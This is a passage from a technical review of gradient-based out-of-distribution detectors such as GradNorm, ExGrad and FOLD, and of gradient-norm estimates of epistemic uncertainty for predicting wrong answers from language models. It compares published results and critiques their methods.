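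GradNorm has no settings for its user to tune, but its results are sensitive to several choices its designers made. Replacing the L1 norm with the L2 norm raises the average FPR95 from 54.70 to 76.83, which is worse than the energy score. Using the gradient of all the network's weights raises it to 69.35. Huang and colleagues compared these options on the same four OOD collections they used for the headline result, which is therefore somewhat optimistic. GradNorm also beat the older scores on smaller images, with an average FPR95 of 28.39 when CIFAR-10 was the familiar data (the best older score had 37.16) and 56.10 when CIFAR-100 was (against 70.57). It did less well on larger networks, and tripling the width of the 101-layer network raised the ImageNet figure from 55.84 to 66.20.

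### Opposite predictions from the same label

Lee and AlRegib had expected unfamiliar images to produce larger gradients, because the network would have to build new features to fit them. Igoe and colleagues call this the feature-extraction hypothesis. Huang and colleagues reasoned that familiar images would produce larger gradients when the label is uniform, because the network's predictions for them are confident and would have to change a lot to become uniform.

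The last-layer formula supports only the second argument. For hidden states of equal size, the more confident prediction gets the larger gradient. Lee and AlRegib's all-ones label can't reverse this order, because with cross-entropy it only multiplies the gradient by the number of classes. Huang and colleagues also tried the predicted class as the label, which reverses the order, and the detector became much worse. On SUN, its FPR95 was 48 points higher than with the uniform label.

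Lee and AlRegib's near-perfect result on house numbers doesn't support their prediction about direction, because a detector trained on both kinds of image can learn whichever direction holds at each layer. Huang and colleagues retrained that detector with random noise in place of real unfamiliar images, to make the comparison with GradNorm fair. Its average FPR95 on the ImageNet test was 70.15, close to the energy score's. The retrained detector did beat GradNorm on textures, at 43.39 against 61.42, perhaps because noise looks more like a texture than like a plant or a street.

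### Hidden-state size times confidence

With a uniform label, the last-layer formula makes the GradNorm score a product of two numbers:

score = U × V, where U = Σ_j |h_j| and V = Σ_k |p_k − 1/C|

U is the size of the hidden state, and V is the distance between the prediction and the uniform distribution. Huang and colleagues attributed GradNorm's success to this factorisation, because the product combines information from the hidden state and the output. On the ImageNet test, the average FPR95 was 71.00 for U alone and 73.18 for V alone, both close to the energy score's result, and 54.70 for the product.

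Their experiments with temperature fit this account. Dividing the class scores by a very low temperature before the softmax gives one class almost all the probability in nearly every prediction, so V becomes almost the same for every image and only U can distinguish them. At a temperature of 1/16, GradNorm's FPR95 was 70.95, almost the same as for U alone.

Igoe and colleagues instead concluded from the same factorisation that the backward pass adds nothing, because the forward pass already supplies everything in the score. The same is true of the features in Introspective Learning. They tested whether other gradient scores do better, and whether GradNorm even beats its own V term.

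One of their alternatives is ExGrad, the averaging rule from the last row of the earlier table of stand-in labels. If the label is class k, the last-layer gradient has an L1 norm of 2(1 − p_k)U. Averaging over the classes, weighted by their predicted probabilities, gives

ExGrad = 2U × Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k)

ExGrad's V term is the sum of p_k(1 − p_k) over the classes. Each summand is the variance of a yes-or-no event with probability p_k, so the sum is large when the network's prediction is uncertain. A high ExGrad score therefore indicates an unfamiliar image, whereas a high GradNorm score indicates a familiar one.

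Igoe and colleagues tested networks that were each trained on one of three small image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) or CIFAR-10. They showed each network images from the other two collections, which made six pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data. They computed most scores twice, once from the last layer's gradient and once from the gradient of all the weights.

| Score | Gradient used | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation |
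|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | All weights | 0.892 | 0.087 |
| GradNorm | Last layer | 0.906 | 0.092 |
| ExGrad | Last layer | 0.925 | 0.047 |
| ExGrad | All weights | 0.926 | 0.053 |
| ExGrad's V term | None | 0.933 | 0.063 |
| GradNorm's V term | None | 0.935 | 0.064 |

The two scores that use no gradient have the highest means. The standard deviations are larger than the differences between the methods, but they reflect how much the six pairs vary in difficulty, not how precise each measurement is, so comparing the methods pair by pair is more informative. GradNorm's V term beat last-layer GradNorm on five of the six pairs, and ExGrad's V term beat both versions of ExGrad on five. Since the six pairs share only three networks, this is weak evidence that the V terms are generally better, but decent evidence that the gradients gave no advantage on these tasks.

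The exceptions show how U affects each method. When the CIFAR-10 network saw house numbers, GradNorm had an AUROC of 0.995, compared with 0.948 for its V term alone. The unfamiliar images presumably had smaller hidden states, which lowered their GradNorm scores as intended. Smaller hidden states also lower the ExGrad score, which should rise for unfamiliar images, and last-layer ExGrad did worse than its V term (0.919 against 0.944). When the house-number network saw handwritten digits, U instead helped ExGrad, raising its AUROC from 0.813 to 0.840, and hurt GradNorm, lowering its AUROC from 0.811 to 0.735. So the size of the hidden state isn't a dependable sign of familiarity, even among these simple datasets.

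It was more useful on ImageNet. Using the same network and OOD images as Huang and colleagues, Igoe and colleagues found a mean AUROC of 0.864 for GradNorm and 0.816 for its V term alone. But multiplying U by the energy score, which again requires no gradients, gave 0.879 and beat GradNorm on all four OOD collections. Changing the norm used for U raised this to 0.917, although they chose that norm using the test images and acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair.

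ExGrad's AUROC fell to 0.694 on ImageNet, below the 0.799 of its V term alone. Igoe and colleagues were unsure why, but suggested that the larger number of classes might be responsible. The direction of U seems enough to explain the drop, since familiar ImageNet images tend to have larger hidden states, which raise a score that should be low for them. Igoe and colleagues also reversed the V term so that it agreed with U, and got 0.748, which is harder to explain. On each OOD collection, the product of U and the reversed V has an AUROC within 0.005 of what Huang and colleagues found for U alone, as if V had hardly varied. A scaling choice in the code could have caused this.

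The last-layer GradNorm score contains no information beyond what is in the hidden state and the output, so GradNorm's success isn't evidence that gradients hold any. The KL divergence from a uniform label isn't essential either, since scores with quite different labels did as well or better on the small datasets. GradNorm remains a usable detector, and Igoe and colleagues leave open the possibility that gradients contain useful information that these methods don't use.

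### Could gradients deeper in the network carry more?

The factorisation covers only the last layer. Gradients at earlier layers also depend on sensitivities that p and h don't determine, but the evidence suggests that their size adds little to detection. Huang and colleagues computed GradNorm separately for each of the network's four blocks of layers. From the earliest block to the latest, the average FPR95 was 73.52, 74.34, 71.73 and 65.07, and the last layer alone did best, at 54.70. In the six-pair test, using all the weights made GradNorm slightly worse and improved ExGrad by only 0.001.

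Igoe and colleagues also tried to test the feature-extraction hypothesis directly. They argued that, with an ordinary gradient score, the network could fit a single image to a new label without learning anything about images in general. Their BatchGrad score therefore adds one correctly labelled training image from each class to the loss. If unfamiliar images require new features, the gradient of all the weights should then be more informative than the gradient of the last layer alone. However, the full gradient had a mean AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.925 for the last layer.

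The whole difference comes from the CIFAR-10 network, where the all-weights version scored 0.505 and 0.502, which is no better than guessing. On the other four pairs, both versions averaged about 0.93. Gradients from the ten training images may have swamped the test image's gradient in the CIFAR-10 network, and if so, the result provides little evidence about feature extraction. The experiment does not support the hypothesis, but I don't think it is strong evidence against it either.

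Related work tries to estimate a classifier's accuracy on a new, unlabelled dataset. *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) proposed GdScore, a single number for the whole dataset. Each image's stand-in label is the predicted class if its probability exceeds 0.5, and a random class otherwise. GdScore is the size of the last-layer gradient of the average loss on these labels. Xie and colleagues expected it to be larger when the network is less accurate, the reverse of what Huang and colleagues expected for GradNorm.

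They then used both scores to predict accuracy across many shifted datasets and measured the fit with R², the share of variation in accuracy that a straight line through the scores explains.

| Data | GradNorm, R² | GdScore, R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.951 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.978 | 0.983 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.894 | 0.971 |
| Office-31 | 0.596 | 0.675 |
| Office-Home | 0.848 | 0.876 |
| Entity-30 | 0.964 | 0.970 |
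| Living-17 | 0.942 | 0.949 |

R² is the same whether the line slopes up or down, so two scores designed to move in opposite directions can both do well. Both probably do well because distorted images make predictions less confident, which brings the predictions closer to a uniform label and further from a label that names one class. Xie and colleagues prove that the gradient's size is at most twice the average product of the same two quantities as in the factorisation, the hidden state's size and the probability the network did not assign to the right class. Their statement of the bound omits the factor of two. They also tried gradients from earlier blocks and from the whole network, and concluded that the last layer was sufficient.

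All of these methods reduce the gradient to its size. For a 50-layer ResNet, this replaces about 25.6 million derivatives, one per weight, with a single number, which discards nearly everything about how they are arranged. The best case for using deeper gradients comes from a method that keeps some of that arrangement, described in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023). The method avoids choosing a label by differentiating the energy score, which gives the average of all the class scores' gradients, weighted by the predicted probabilities. It computes this for every weight in the network, then keeps only the components along a limited number of directions that are common in the training data.

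On CIFAR-10, 200 directions reconstructed the gradients of familiar test images with an error of 8%, compared with 87% for house numbers. So the gradients of unfamiliar images point largely in directions that training images rarely produce, a difference that the norm does not capture. For ImageNet, Wu and colleagues used the average gradient of each of the 1,000 classes as the directions. They trained a new linear classifier on the resulting 1,000 numbers per image and applied existing OOD scores to it. The table compares their best FPR95 from hidden states with their best from gradients, averaged over the usual four OOD collections.

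| Network | Hidden states | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.70 | 23.03 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 50.11 | 43.16 |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.47 | 37.96 |
| Vision transformer | 29.17 | 23.75 |

The gradient method's advantage on ResNet-50 depends on a suspicious result on Places, where its FPR95 of 0.00 means that it rejected every unfamiliar image. On the other networks, the best FPR95 scores in the table for Places are between 35 and 54. On SUN, which contains much the same kinds of scene, the ResNet-50 detector has an FPR95 of 45.34. Wu and colleagues take the perfect score as a sign of a large difference in gradient space, and illustrate it with one image from each dataset. The score could also reflect a difference in how they prepared the images. Without Places, the gradient method averages 30.7 and the hidden-state method 29.8, so the advantage disappears.

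The gains of five to seven points on the other three networks are harder to dismiss. But the gradient scores come from a newly trained classifier and the hidden-state scores do not, and the main experiments don't train such a classifier on last-layer gradients or hidden states. Prabhushankar and AlRegib did run controls of this kind for Introspective Learning. A layer's gradient also combines a signal from the backward pass with the activations that entered that layer on the forward pass, so deeper gradients may help simply because they include the hidden states of earlier layers. A detector could use those hidden states directly and avoid the backward pass, which accounts for nearly all of the roughly three quarters of a second that the gradient method takes per image on ResNet-50.

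Wu and colleagues' paper also shows that confusion persisted over whether unfamiliar images have larger or smaller gradients. Its introduction describes familiar images as having smaller gradients and presents GradNorm as a method inspired by this. Two pages later, it describes GradNorm as finding smaller gradients on unfamiliar images.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

More recent detectors have better reported results, but they add little support for the claim that gradients carry extra information. *Gradient Short-Circuit* (Gu, Qiao and Li, 2025) builds on the observation that gradient directions are consistent around familiar images and disorganised around unfamiliar ones. Its method takes the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the hidden state, sets the 5% of hidden-state entries with the largest derivatives to zero, and computes the energy score from what remains.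 The idea is that confident predictions on unfamiliar images often come from a few accidental activations.

They apply this to the final hidden state in most of the convolutional networks they tested. There, each class score is a weighted sum of the entries of h, so its gradient is that class's row of last-layer weights. Every image that the network assigns to the same class therefore has the same gradient. The method amounts to looking up the predicted class's largest weights and ignoring the matching entries of h. This may well be a good idea, but it needs no backward pass and doesn't use any difference between the gradients of familiar and unfamiliar images within a class.

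The reported FPR95 on CIFAR-10 is 7.91, against 13.92 for the best competing method. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the four figures average 24.9, against 29.9 for the same competitor. However, the ImageNet comparison is unreliable because six of the older methods have identical results for ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, including the standard deviations. Two different networks would not produce the same figures, so at least one set must be wrong.

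*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Park, Jung and colleagues (2026), studies curvature, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. Park and colleagues estimated the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes this curvature, for all the weights of several classifiers and found more curvature on unfamiliar data. On CIFAR-10, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which measures curvature in the steepest direction, was about 203 for familiar images, 1,228 for unfamiliar images with similar content and 3,417 for very different images. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 702, 1,171 and 1,972.

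Estimating that matrix for each new image would be slow, so their detector, FOLD, uses curvature with respect to the hidden state. It can be worked out by hand. The second derivatives of the energy score with respect to the class scores form a matrix whose diagonal entries are p_k(1 − p_k). They add up to Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k), which is exactly ExGrad's V term. Carrying the calculation back through the last layer, where w_k is the row of weights for class k, gives

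Σ_k p_k ‖w_k‖² − ‖Σ_k p_k w_k‖²

This is the spread of the class weight vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities. Splitting probability between dog and fox raises it less than the same split between two classes with very different weights. FOLD refines the V term that Igoe and colleagues tested four years earlier and, like V, needs only a forward pass. The refinement makes no difference on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it raises the AUROC from 0.841 to 0.857.

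Before computing the probabilities, FOLD also divides the hidden state by its length raised to a power α between 0 and 1. This gives a cleaner test of whether the size of the hidden state matters. On CIFAR-10, removing the size completely (α = 1) works about as well as any other setting. On a 200-class version of ImageNet, removing the size completely raises FPR95 from 44.10 to 88.56, while removing part of it lowers FPR95 to 40.16. Igoe and colleagues had found the same contrast: U was mostly unhelpful on small datasets but valuable on ImageNet.

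Park and colleagues compared FOLD with 13 other detectors, not including GradNorm, on OpenOOD, a standard set of benchmarks. The table shows a selection. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training images, ReAct caps unusually large activations, and ASH removes many of the activations and rescales the rest. AutoFOLD is a version of FOLD that sets α using only familiar images.

| Method | AUROC, average of four benchmarks | FPR95, average of four benchmarks | AUROC, ImageNet | FPR95, ImageNet |
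|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.844 | 48.73 | 0.816 | 57.14 |
| KNN | 0.862 | 43.24 | 0.826 | 48.83 |
| ReAct | 0.863 | 47.65 | 0.872 | 42.46 |
| ASH | 0.838 | 55.58 | 0.887 | 37.02 |
| FOLD | 0.872 | 42.42 | 0.857 | 48.35 |
| FOLD with ReAct | 0.879 | 40.12 | 0.880 | 40.36 |
| AutoFOLD | 0.862 | 43.67 | 0.844 | 46.93 |

FOLD combined with ReAct has the best averages, but they are only modestly better than those of the older methods, and ASH still has the higher AUROC on ImageNet. When FOLD sets α automatically, its average AUROC drops to that of KNN. Even the best of these detectors accepts about 40% of unfamiliar images as familiar.

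Such rankings also depend on how the classifier was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors, of which only GradNorm uses gradients, on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. No detector was best in every case. Average detection improved with classification accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the original ResNet-50 recipe, then declined slightly as newer recipes raised accuracy further. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline partly to training methods that blend images together, which compress the hidden states and narrow the range of the top class scores. Detectors that rely on the network's outputs or on particular patterns of activation lost the most performance. GradNorm's U and V also depend on outputs and activations, so a threshold or ranking established on one network may not hold for another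 with the same architecture and training images.

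## The squared gradient norm as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty

Grünefeld and colleagues start from the Bayesian definition of epistemic uncertainty and, after two approximations, arrive at the squared length of the predicted probability's gradient. For the detectors of unfamiliar images, researchers chose a gradient first and then found by experiment what its size indicated.

### From plausible weights to a gradient

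Training ends with one setting of the weights, θ*. The posterior assigns a probability to every possible setting, given the training data. If p(θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ gives to some answer, the epistemic uncertainty to be estimated is the variance of p(θ) over the posterior.

Computing this variance exactly is infeasible for a large network. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore approximate p(θ) by a straight line near the trained weights:

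p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*)

Here g is the gradient of p at θ*. The first term is a constant and has no variance, which leaves

Var[p(θ)] ≈ gᵀΣg

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the weights. Its diagonal entries give the variance of each weight, and the others describe how pairs of weights vary together. Statisticians call this the delta method. A prediction is uncertain if it depends heavily on weights that the data left loose.

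The second approximation is that all weights are equally uncertain and vary independently, so that Σ = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. The variance is then σ²‖g‖². Since σ² is the same for every input, it doesn't affect how one network's predictions rank by uncertainty, and Grünefeld and colleagues set it to 1.

The derivative of −log p is −1/p times the derivative of p, so g is p times as long as the cross-entropy gradient when the same answer is used as the label. For the cat-dog-fox network with h = (2, 1), the last-layer value of ‖g‖² for "cat" is 0.06 when the prediction is confident and 0.43 when it is unsure. The score is still low when the network confidently mislabels a Shiba Inu.

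The same expansion estimates aleatoric uncertainty as p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, which ExGrad sums over the classes. The derivation assumes that the trained network's prediction equals the average prediction over the posterior. But under that assumption p(1 − p) is the total variance, including the epistemic part, because the linear approximation drops the term that would subtract it. The "aleatoric" score therefore measures ordinary confidence and can't distinguish an ambiguous question from a gap in the model's knowledge.

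For a written answer, Grünefeld and colleagues average the probabilities of its tokens and differentiate the average, which takes one backward pass. The score is the squared norm of this gradient, so it depends on the directions of the individual tokens' gradients. Ten gradients of length 1 give a score of 1 if they all point the same way, and 0.1 if they are at right angles to each other. Longer answers may therefore get lower scores for reasons unrelated to what the model knows.

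### What the identity covariance leaves out

A classifier with two weights shows what the formula measures. Logistic regression gives the first of two classes the probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−wᵀx)), where x is the input and w the weights. The gradient of p is p(1 − p)x, so the score is p²(1 − p)²‖x‖². With w = (2, 0), three inputs give:

| Input | Probability | Squared gradient norm |
|---|---|---|
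| (0.5, 0) | 0.73 | 0.0097 |
| (3, 0) | 0.998 | 0.00005 |
| (0, 3) | 0.5 | 0.56 |

The last two inputs are equally far from the origin, but (0, 3) lies on the boundary between the classes and scores about 10,000 times as high. A distant input on the confident side scores near zero however little data the classifier saw there. (The 0.56 can't be a literal variance, since the variance of a probability never exceeds 0.25. Only the ranking means anything.)

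The score depends on the amount of training data only through the trained weights. The usual way to include the amount of data directly is the Laplace approximation. *Identity Curvature Laplace Approximation for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhdanov, Dereka and Kolesnikov, 2023) describes this as a Gaussian distribution centred on the trained weights. Its covariance is the inverse of the Hessian (the curvature matrix) of the training loss. A weight has a small variance if moving it raises the loss steeply, because the data constrain it tightly, and a large variance if the loss is flat.

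Suppose the classifier was trained on 1,000 examples at (0, 3), half from each class. Each adds 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 to the curvature along the second weight, for a total of 2,250, and a prior with variance 1 adds 1. The Laplace estimate at (0, 3) is then 0.5625/2,251, or about 0.00025. Without those examples, it would be 0.56. The squared gradient norm is 0.56 in both cases, even though the uncertainty with the examples is almost entirely aleatoric.

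The full covariance matrix of a billion weights has 10^18 entries, so engineers keep only its diagonal, certain blocks, or the part for the last layer. The curvature also has to be computed from the training data, which the developers of language models rarely release, so anyone else has to substitute other text.

### Is a covariance from the wrong data worse than none?

Grünefeld and colleagues argue that it often is. Weights that are rarely used on the substitute data will look poorly constrained even if the real training data constrained them tightly, so the errors depend on what the substitute data contain. The identity is also wrong, but its errors don't favour one topic over another.

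They tested this on small classifiers with symmetrical two-dimensional problems, computing the curvature from only the top or the bottom half of the data. When the classes formed concentric rings, the ratio of average uncertainty in the top half of the plane to that in the bottom half should have been about 1. It was 1.06 with the identity, 0.05 with curvature from the top half, and 19.1 with curvature from the bottom half. The evidence was weaker for XOR, where each class occupies two opposite quadrants. The ratio was 1.45 with the identity and 0.62 with curvature from the top half, which is only slightly more lopsided.

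They also trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to sort messages into 20 newsgroups, and compared each covariance's ranking of test messages with the ranking from a pooled sample of topics. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match, was 0.979 for the identity and between 0.920 and 0.962 for curvature from a single group of topics. Each single-group covariance understated uncertainty most on its own topics. Mixing topics did not reliably help. Two of the four three-group mixtures were more even across topics than the identity, and one was much less even. The comparison probably favours the identity, because it used only 200 messages per covariance for the 15,380 weights of the last layer. Where those messages provide little information about a weight, the reference covariance stays close to its prior, which is the identity.

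The other argument applies to large networks, where the loss curves sharply in a few directions and is nearly flat in the rest. Practitioners add a constant to the curvature before inverting it. In the flat directions this constant is much larger than the curvature, so the inverse there is close to a multiple of the identity.

That covers most directions, but perhaps not the important ones. Wu and colleagues found that 200 directions common in training captured nearly all of the gradient for familiar CIFAR-10 images but little of it for images of house numbers. Training presumably constrained the weights in those directions. An accurate covariance would shrink the scores of familiar inputs and leave those of unfamiliar inputs nearly unchanged. Using the identity instead removes this contrast. Grünefeld and colleagues mention that ordinary training partly makes up for this, because it tends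 to shrink the gradients of examples the network has learned well.

### Checks against sampled posteriors

For small networks, the posterior variance can be measured by sampling. Grünefeld and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws many settings of the weights in proportion to their probability, and compared the variance across these settings with the squared gradient norm. The table gives Spearman correlations with the sampled variance.

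| Problem | Squared gradient norm | Laplace approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, straight boundary | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two classes, XOR | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Two classes, rings | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Regression, straight line | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Regression, curve | 0.81 | 0.97 |

On three problems with more than two classes, the squared norm's correlations were 0.91 to 0.97. The Laplace approximation hardly improves on it in classification, which Grünefeld and colleagues take as evidence that curvature matters little there. The small improvement also means that the poor result on rings comes mostly from something the two estimates share, most likely the linear approximation around a single setting of the weights. In regression, where the network predicts a number, using the identity matrix in place of the curvature clearly makes the estimate worse. On the harder problem, the curvature varied by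 a factor of about 15,000 between directions, and including it raised the correlation from 0.81 to 0.97.

To test the argument about scale, they trained classifiers with between 12 and about a million weights. The correlation was 0.97 for the smallest, fell as low as 0.66 at middle sizes, and recovered to 0.87 for the largest. A second series went up to 67 million weights and used as its reference an approximation of the posterior that needs less compute. Its rank correlations never fell below 0.96, but that reference treats the weights as independent, as the identity does. The linear correlation in this series fell to 0.64, rose to 0.79 at 266,000 weights, and fell to 0.70 at the largest size. The evidence for steady improvement with scale is therefore mixed, and neither series reaches the size of the language models they tested next, which have at least a billion weights.

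### The reply about unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a standard test for such estimates. *probly* (2026), which presents software for uncertainty estimation, notes that OOD detection is most often used as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. Grünefeld and colleagues argue that it tests the wrong quantity, since a model needn't be epistemically uncertain about an input far from its training data. Their example is a linear classifier, which can't be very uncertain far from its decision boundary.

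Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that with unlimited training data, the posterior shrinks to a point and epistemic uncertainty vanishes, yet unfamiliar inputs still exist. To show the effect, they fitted a last-layer Laplace approximation to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, it got worse at detecting unfamiliar images, and its performance approached that of a single network with fixed weights.

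The reply is right about the definition, but it doesn't justify every low score on a distant input. In the logistic example, suppose the first weight has a standard deviation of 1 around its value of 2, as the identity covariance implies if taken literally. Integrating over that distribution gives a true variance of about 0.016 at (3, 0), compared with 0.0095 at (0.5, 0). The squared gradient norm ranks these two inputs the other way round. Further out, the squared norm approaches zero, but the true variance approaches 0.022, because there is a 2.3% chance that the weight is negative and the whole side belongs to the other class. The reply would hold if the data had pinned the weight down to within 0.1, since the true variance would then vanish too. When data are scarce, the score is low because the straight-line approximation misses the uncertainty.

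Earlier Bayesian work avoided this by applying the Gaussian to the class scores, before the function that turns them into probabilities. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) studies a common type of network whose confidence can grow without limit far from the training data, and proves that a Gaussian over the weights, even in the last layer only, prevents this. Their follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), shows that even with this Gaussian, the networks can still be too confident far from the data, because the variance of the scores grows only with the square of the distance.

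Grünefeld and colleagues cite the method of Zhdanov and colleagues as a precedent for the identity covariance. That method replaces last-layer curvature with the identity, and it matched or beat the curvature-based versions in five of six OOD comparisons, usually by less than 0.01 in AUROC. But it also works on class scores, whose last-layer gradient is the hidden state h, so the variance is proportional to the squared length of h and doesn't shrink when the prediction is confident. In the logistic example, the estimate would be 9 at (3, 0) and 0.25 at (0.5, 0). This is a different estimate from ‖g‖², and OOD comparisons are the kind of test that Grünefeld and colleagues reject.

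### Predicting wrong answers from language models

Grünefeld and colleagues then asked whether their estimates predict which answers a language model gets right. They used Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 1B and Phi-4, with questions from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. TriviaQA tests recall of facts, such as the title of Michael Jackson's 1988 autobiography. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds.

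For comparison, they used P(True), in which the model judges whether its own answer is correct, and semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. For each method, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts correctness from the score. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the four models.

| Method | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
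| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Aleatoric estimate, p(1 − p) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic estimate, ‖g‖² | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Both estimates together | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The gradient alone performed close to chance on both sets of questions. Most of the combined score came from the predicted probabilities, which need no backward pass. On TruthfulQA, adding the gradient raised the score by 0.03, a statistically significant gain, but the effect varied by model. Phi-4's score rose from 0.59 to 0.69 and OLMo's from 0.51 to 0.57, while the scores of both Llama models fell slightly. The method's clearest advantage is speed. It took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per answer and was 46 to 107 times as fast as the alternatives, which have to generate extra answers.

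Grünefeld and colleagues explain the difference between the benchmarks by what the models learned. On TriviaQA, a model may have memorised a false fact as firmly as a true one, so its weights are settled either way. On TruthfulQA, the popular answer competes with the true one, and P(True) does badly because the model judges its answers with the same misconceptions that produced them. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. The benchmarks also differ in how many answers count as correct. The explanation also fits the aleatoric estimate better than the epistemic one, because more training text won't resolve the conflict if both answers keep appearing in the same proportions.

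Uncertainty can be a good deal more informative about correctness on TriviaQA. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.904 there by combining other uncertainty scores with information about whether the question was ambiguous, though this approach needs training data labelled for ambiguity.

The most damaging result came when Grünefeld and colleagues fitted the logistic regression to three models and tested it on the fourth. The gradient's average AUROC was 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA, no better than guessing. They attribute this to the unknown σ², which differs between models, but dividing by the size of the weights didn't help.

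The results for Phi-4 raise doubts about whether a larger gradient means a less reliable answer, as the theory predicts. On TruthfulQA, Phi-4's AUROC was 0.63 when the regression was fitted to its own answers and 0.37 when it was fitted to the other models'. Since the regression had only one input, these mirror-image results mean that the two fits linked gradient size to reliability in opposite directions. Differences in scale among the three training models might have caused the reversal, but the main test didn't check the predicted direction, because it let each model's regression learn either one. Grünefeld and colleagues themselves warn that results vary too much across models and repeated runs to rely on the estimates when judging individual answers.

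### Questions with several right answers

If a question has several right answers, a model can spread its probability among them without being uncertain about the facts. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied how this affects estimates of epistemic uncertainty. They define epistemic uncertainty differently, as the KL divergence from the true distribution of answers to the model's distribution. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match.

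If there is only one right answer, this divergence is −log p for that answer. A model that spreads its probability widely can't assign much of it to the right answer, so high entropy guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. If the model is accurate on average, confident mistakes are rare, so low entropy usually means low epistemic uncertainty.

Neither rule holds when a question has several right answers. Suppose someone asks for one component of the fire triangle (heat, fuel and oxygen), and the model gives each a probability of one third. If all three are equally common answers, the divergence is zero. If the question had only one right answer, the same prediction would have a divergence of log 3, or about 1.1. Tomov and colleagues prove that no function of the predicted probabilities can distinguish such cases.

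Ensembles, which compare the predictions of several models, have a similar problem. Three models might each be certain of a different component, so that they disagree as much as possible even though their average is exactly right. Grünefeld and colleagues cite these findings among their reasons for measuring variance instead of the mutual information that ensembles usually report. But variance is also at its maximum in this example. A Bayesian could answer that the three models do disagree and that their average is right only by luck, so the example counts as a failure only under Tomov and colleagues' definition.

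They tested six models, taking the frequency of each answer's supporting fact in Wikipedia as the true distribution. MAQA* and AmbigQA* are their versions of two existing sets of ambiguous questions. The table shows the range of concordance across models. Concordance is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher score has the higher epistemic uncertainty. Guessing would give 0.5.

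| Estimate | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe on hidden states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |

For the most ambiguous questions, many of the estimates ranked cases in the wrong order. The evidence for this collapse is convincing, but the choice of target, divergence from the Wikipedia frequencies, is debatable. A model that gives "oxygen" 90% and the other two components 5% each has a divergence of about 1.06, nearly as high as in the log 3 case, although most people would say it had answered correctly.

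Tomov and colleagues didn't test gradients, and their proof doesn't rule them out, because ‖g‖² depends on more than the predicted probabilities. But the logistic example gives little reason for optimism, since the score was still 0.56 after a thousand evenly divided examples.

Ambiguity can also lower uncertainty scores. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that existing methods work best when missing knowledge is the only source of uncertainty. Correct answers got higher scores when questions had many acceptable answers. Vaguely worded questions got low scores because the models answered one interpretation with apparent confidence.

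### Do uncertainty scores track hallucination?

A hallucination is a statement not supported by the material the model should have relied on. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 uncertainty scores on four tasks, using three models from 2023. The families of scores it describes don't include gradient norms, but the results are relevant to the general idea that uncertainty reveals hallucination.

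On short factual questions, every family of scores beat chance on average. On staying faithful to a supplied document, most families were close to chance. For Llama 2 13B on that task, response length was the best predictor, with an AUROC of 0.75, ahead of P(True) at 0.63. The ranking of the scores on one task was almost no guide to their ranking on another, even for the same model. Scores that measure how unusual a response's hidden states are, as some OOD detectors do for images, were among the worst. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that a hallucinated response needn't look unusual, since the model produced it in the ordinary way.

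*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues more broadly that most current methods measure whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, not whether they are correct. These methods therefore miss errors that the model repeats every time. Comparing different models can catch some of these errors. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* reports that when a single model's answers agree with each other, different models disagree more on the wrong answers. This disagreement is a form of epistemic uncertainty, but it depends on having models with quite different weights. The squared gradient norm reflects only small changes to one model's weights, so an error that persists under all of those changes will still get a low score.

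## Finding a language model's knowledge gaps from its gradients

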